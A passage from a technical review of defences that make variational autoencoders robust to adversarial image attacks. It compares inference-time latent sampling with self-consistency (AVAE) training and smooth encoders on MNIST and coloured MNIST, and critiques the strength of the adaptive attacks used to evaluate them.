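Sampling improves reconstructions of both clean and attacked images but lowers classification accuracy on clean ones. Kuzina and colleagues' statement that performance on clean images does not decrease is therefore true only for reconstruction. Accuracy probably falls because they trained the classifier on the encoder's means, and sampling moves the codes away from those means. Training the classifier on the corrected codes might recover some of the lost accuracy.

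Sampling also made regularised VAEs more robust. With a budget of 0.2 on MNIST, it raised the similarity from 0.50 to 0.69 for a $\beta$-VAE and from 0.45 to 0.65 for a $\beta$-TCVAE. An ordinary VAE with sampling scored higher, at 0.76, but combining sampling with regularisation sometimes gave higher classification accuracy. With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, for example, accuracy with sampling was 30% for the $\beta$-VAE and 25% for the ordinary VAE.

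The main drawback is that sampling slows reconstruction. An MNIST reconstruction took 0.0001 seconds without sampling and 0.05 seconds with the 500 steps used in the experiments. For a face reconstructed by NVAE, 1,000 steps raised the time from 0.43 to 63 seconds. On MNIST and coloured MNIST, robustness stopped improving after about 100 steps, so using fewer steps may avoid much of the delay.

#### An attacker who knows about the sampling

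Kuzina and colleagues argue that an attacker may not have the decoder, which the defence needs. They also ran an adaptive attack that maximised the distance between the codes after sampling. The clean and attacked reconstructions stayed about as similar to each other as the clean and attacked inputs were. With large budgets, the attack turned the input itself into another digit, for example a 4 into a 9.

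Kuzina and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence is hard to attack, but their explanation suggests that the attack was weak. Each gradient update used a new random run of the sampler, which could take a different path, so the updates had no consistent direction. Averaging the gradient over many runs would reduce this problem, as Tramèr and colleagues showed on another random VAE defence, but Kuzina and colleagues don't mention trying it. GRILL, a later attack, did about twice as much damage to an NVAE with inference-time sampling as the strongest standard attack did, although sampling still helped.

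### Self-consistency training

Repeatedly encoding and decoding an image with an ordinary VAE can gradually turn it into a different image. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) trace this drift to encoders that don't map the decoder's outputs back to the codes that produced them. They argue that the same inconsistency makes a VAE vulnerable to attack.

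Their Autoencoding VAE (AVAE) encodes an image to a code $z$, decodes that to a generated image $\tilde{x}$, and encodes $\tilde{x}$ to a second code $z'$. Training adds two terms to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\rho(z'|z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z'|\tilde{x})\big].$$

The distribution $p_\rho(z'|z)$ is a Gaussian with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, so its logarithm is $-\lVert z' - \rho z\rVert_2^2/(2(1-\rho^2))$ plus a constant. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the more strongly training pulls the two codes together. The weight on the squared distance is about 2.6 at $\rho = 0.9$ and about 25 at $\rho = 0.99$. The other term keeps the encoder from removing all noise from the second code. The decoder is treated as fixed in both terms, so they train only the encoder.

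AVAE needs no inner attack, and its extra encoding should at most double the computation per update, whereas ten PGD steps multiply it by 11. A developer can also apply the method to an existing VAE without the original training data, because the decoder generates the images.

Consistency alone doesn't remove every weakness. In the linear example, all the decoder's outputs lie in the subspace, so an encoder with the harmful response $3uv^\top$ is perfectly consistent on them. This response affects $z'$ only if $\tilde{x}$ also contains the random pixel noise from the VAE's formal model. In that case, AVAE works partly like training on random noise.

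#### Results on coloured MNIST

Cemgil and colleagues compared AVAE with smooth encoders, which use adversarial training. Kuzina and colleagues reprint the accuracies next to their own. The table shows how often a linear classifier on the latent code recognised the digit under white-box attacks with the stated L-infinity budget. The numbers after "smooth encoder" appear to be the budgets used in training.

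| Method | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth encoder, 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 2% |
| Smooth encoder, 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| AVAE | 97% | 88% | 55% |
| AVAE with smooth encoder, 0.2 | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Ordinary VAE (Kuzina and colleagues) | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Ordinary VAE with sampling (Kuzina and colleagues) | 42% | 16% | 11% |

Cemgil and colleagues conclude that a VAE can perform well under attack without adversarial training. The results at an attack budget of 0.1 support this, since AVAE's accuracy is within four points of both smooth encoders. At 0.2, AVAE is 32 points behind the smooth encoder trained for that budget but far ahead of the one trained at 0.1, whose accuracy falls nearly to zero. AVAE may therefore suit a developer who can't predict the attacker's budget, while adversarial training does better when its training budget is large enough. AVAE-SS,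 presumably the version applied to an existing VAE, reached 73% at 0.1 and 21% at 0.2.

AVAE adds nothing at inference, so an ordinary white-box attack tests the whole defence. However, the accuracies come from a single kind of attack, and Cemgil and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. The accuracies are also for classification, and the reprinted results include no reconstructions under attack.

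On clean images, all the smooth encoders and AVAE variants have squared reconstruction errors between 1,372 and 1,379, about five times the 261 of Kuzina and colleagues' ordinary VAE. Their FIDs are between 11.7 and 15.5, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary VAE. Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the original evaluation and contacted its authors. Such similar errors from six differently trained models do suggest a measurement problem, though the robust encoders may also reconstruct images worse.

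This doubt affects the comparison with sampling more than the one between AVAE and smooth encoders, which come from the same research group. Sampling looks far worse than either at recognising digits, but its accuracy is only 42% even on clean images. Kuzina and colleagues' table has no reconstruction figures for AVAE or smooth encoders, so it can't be used to rank the three on reconstructions, where sampling did best.
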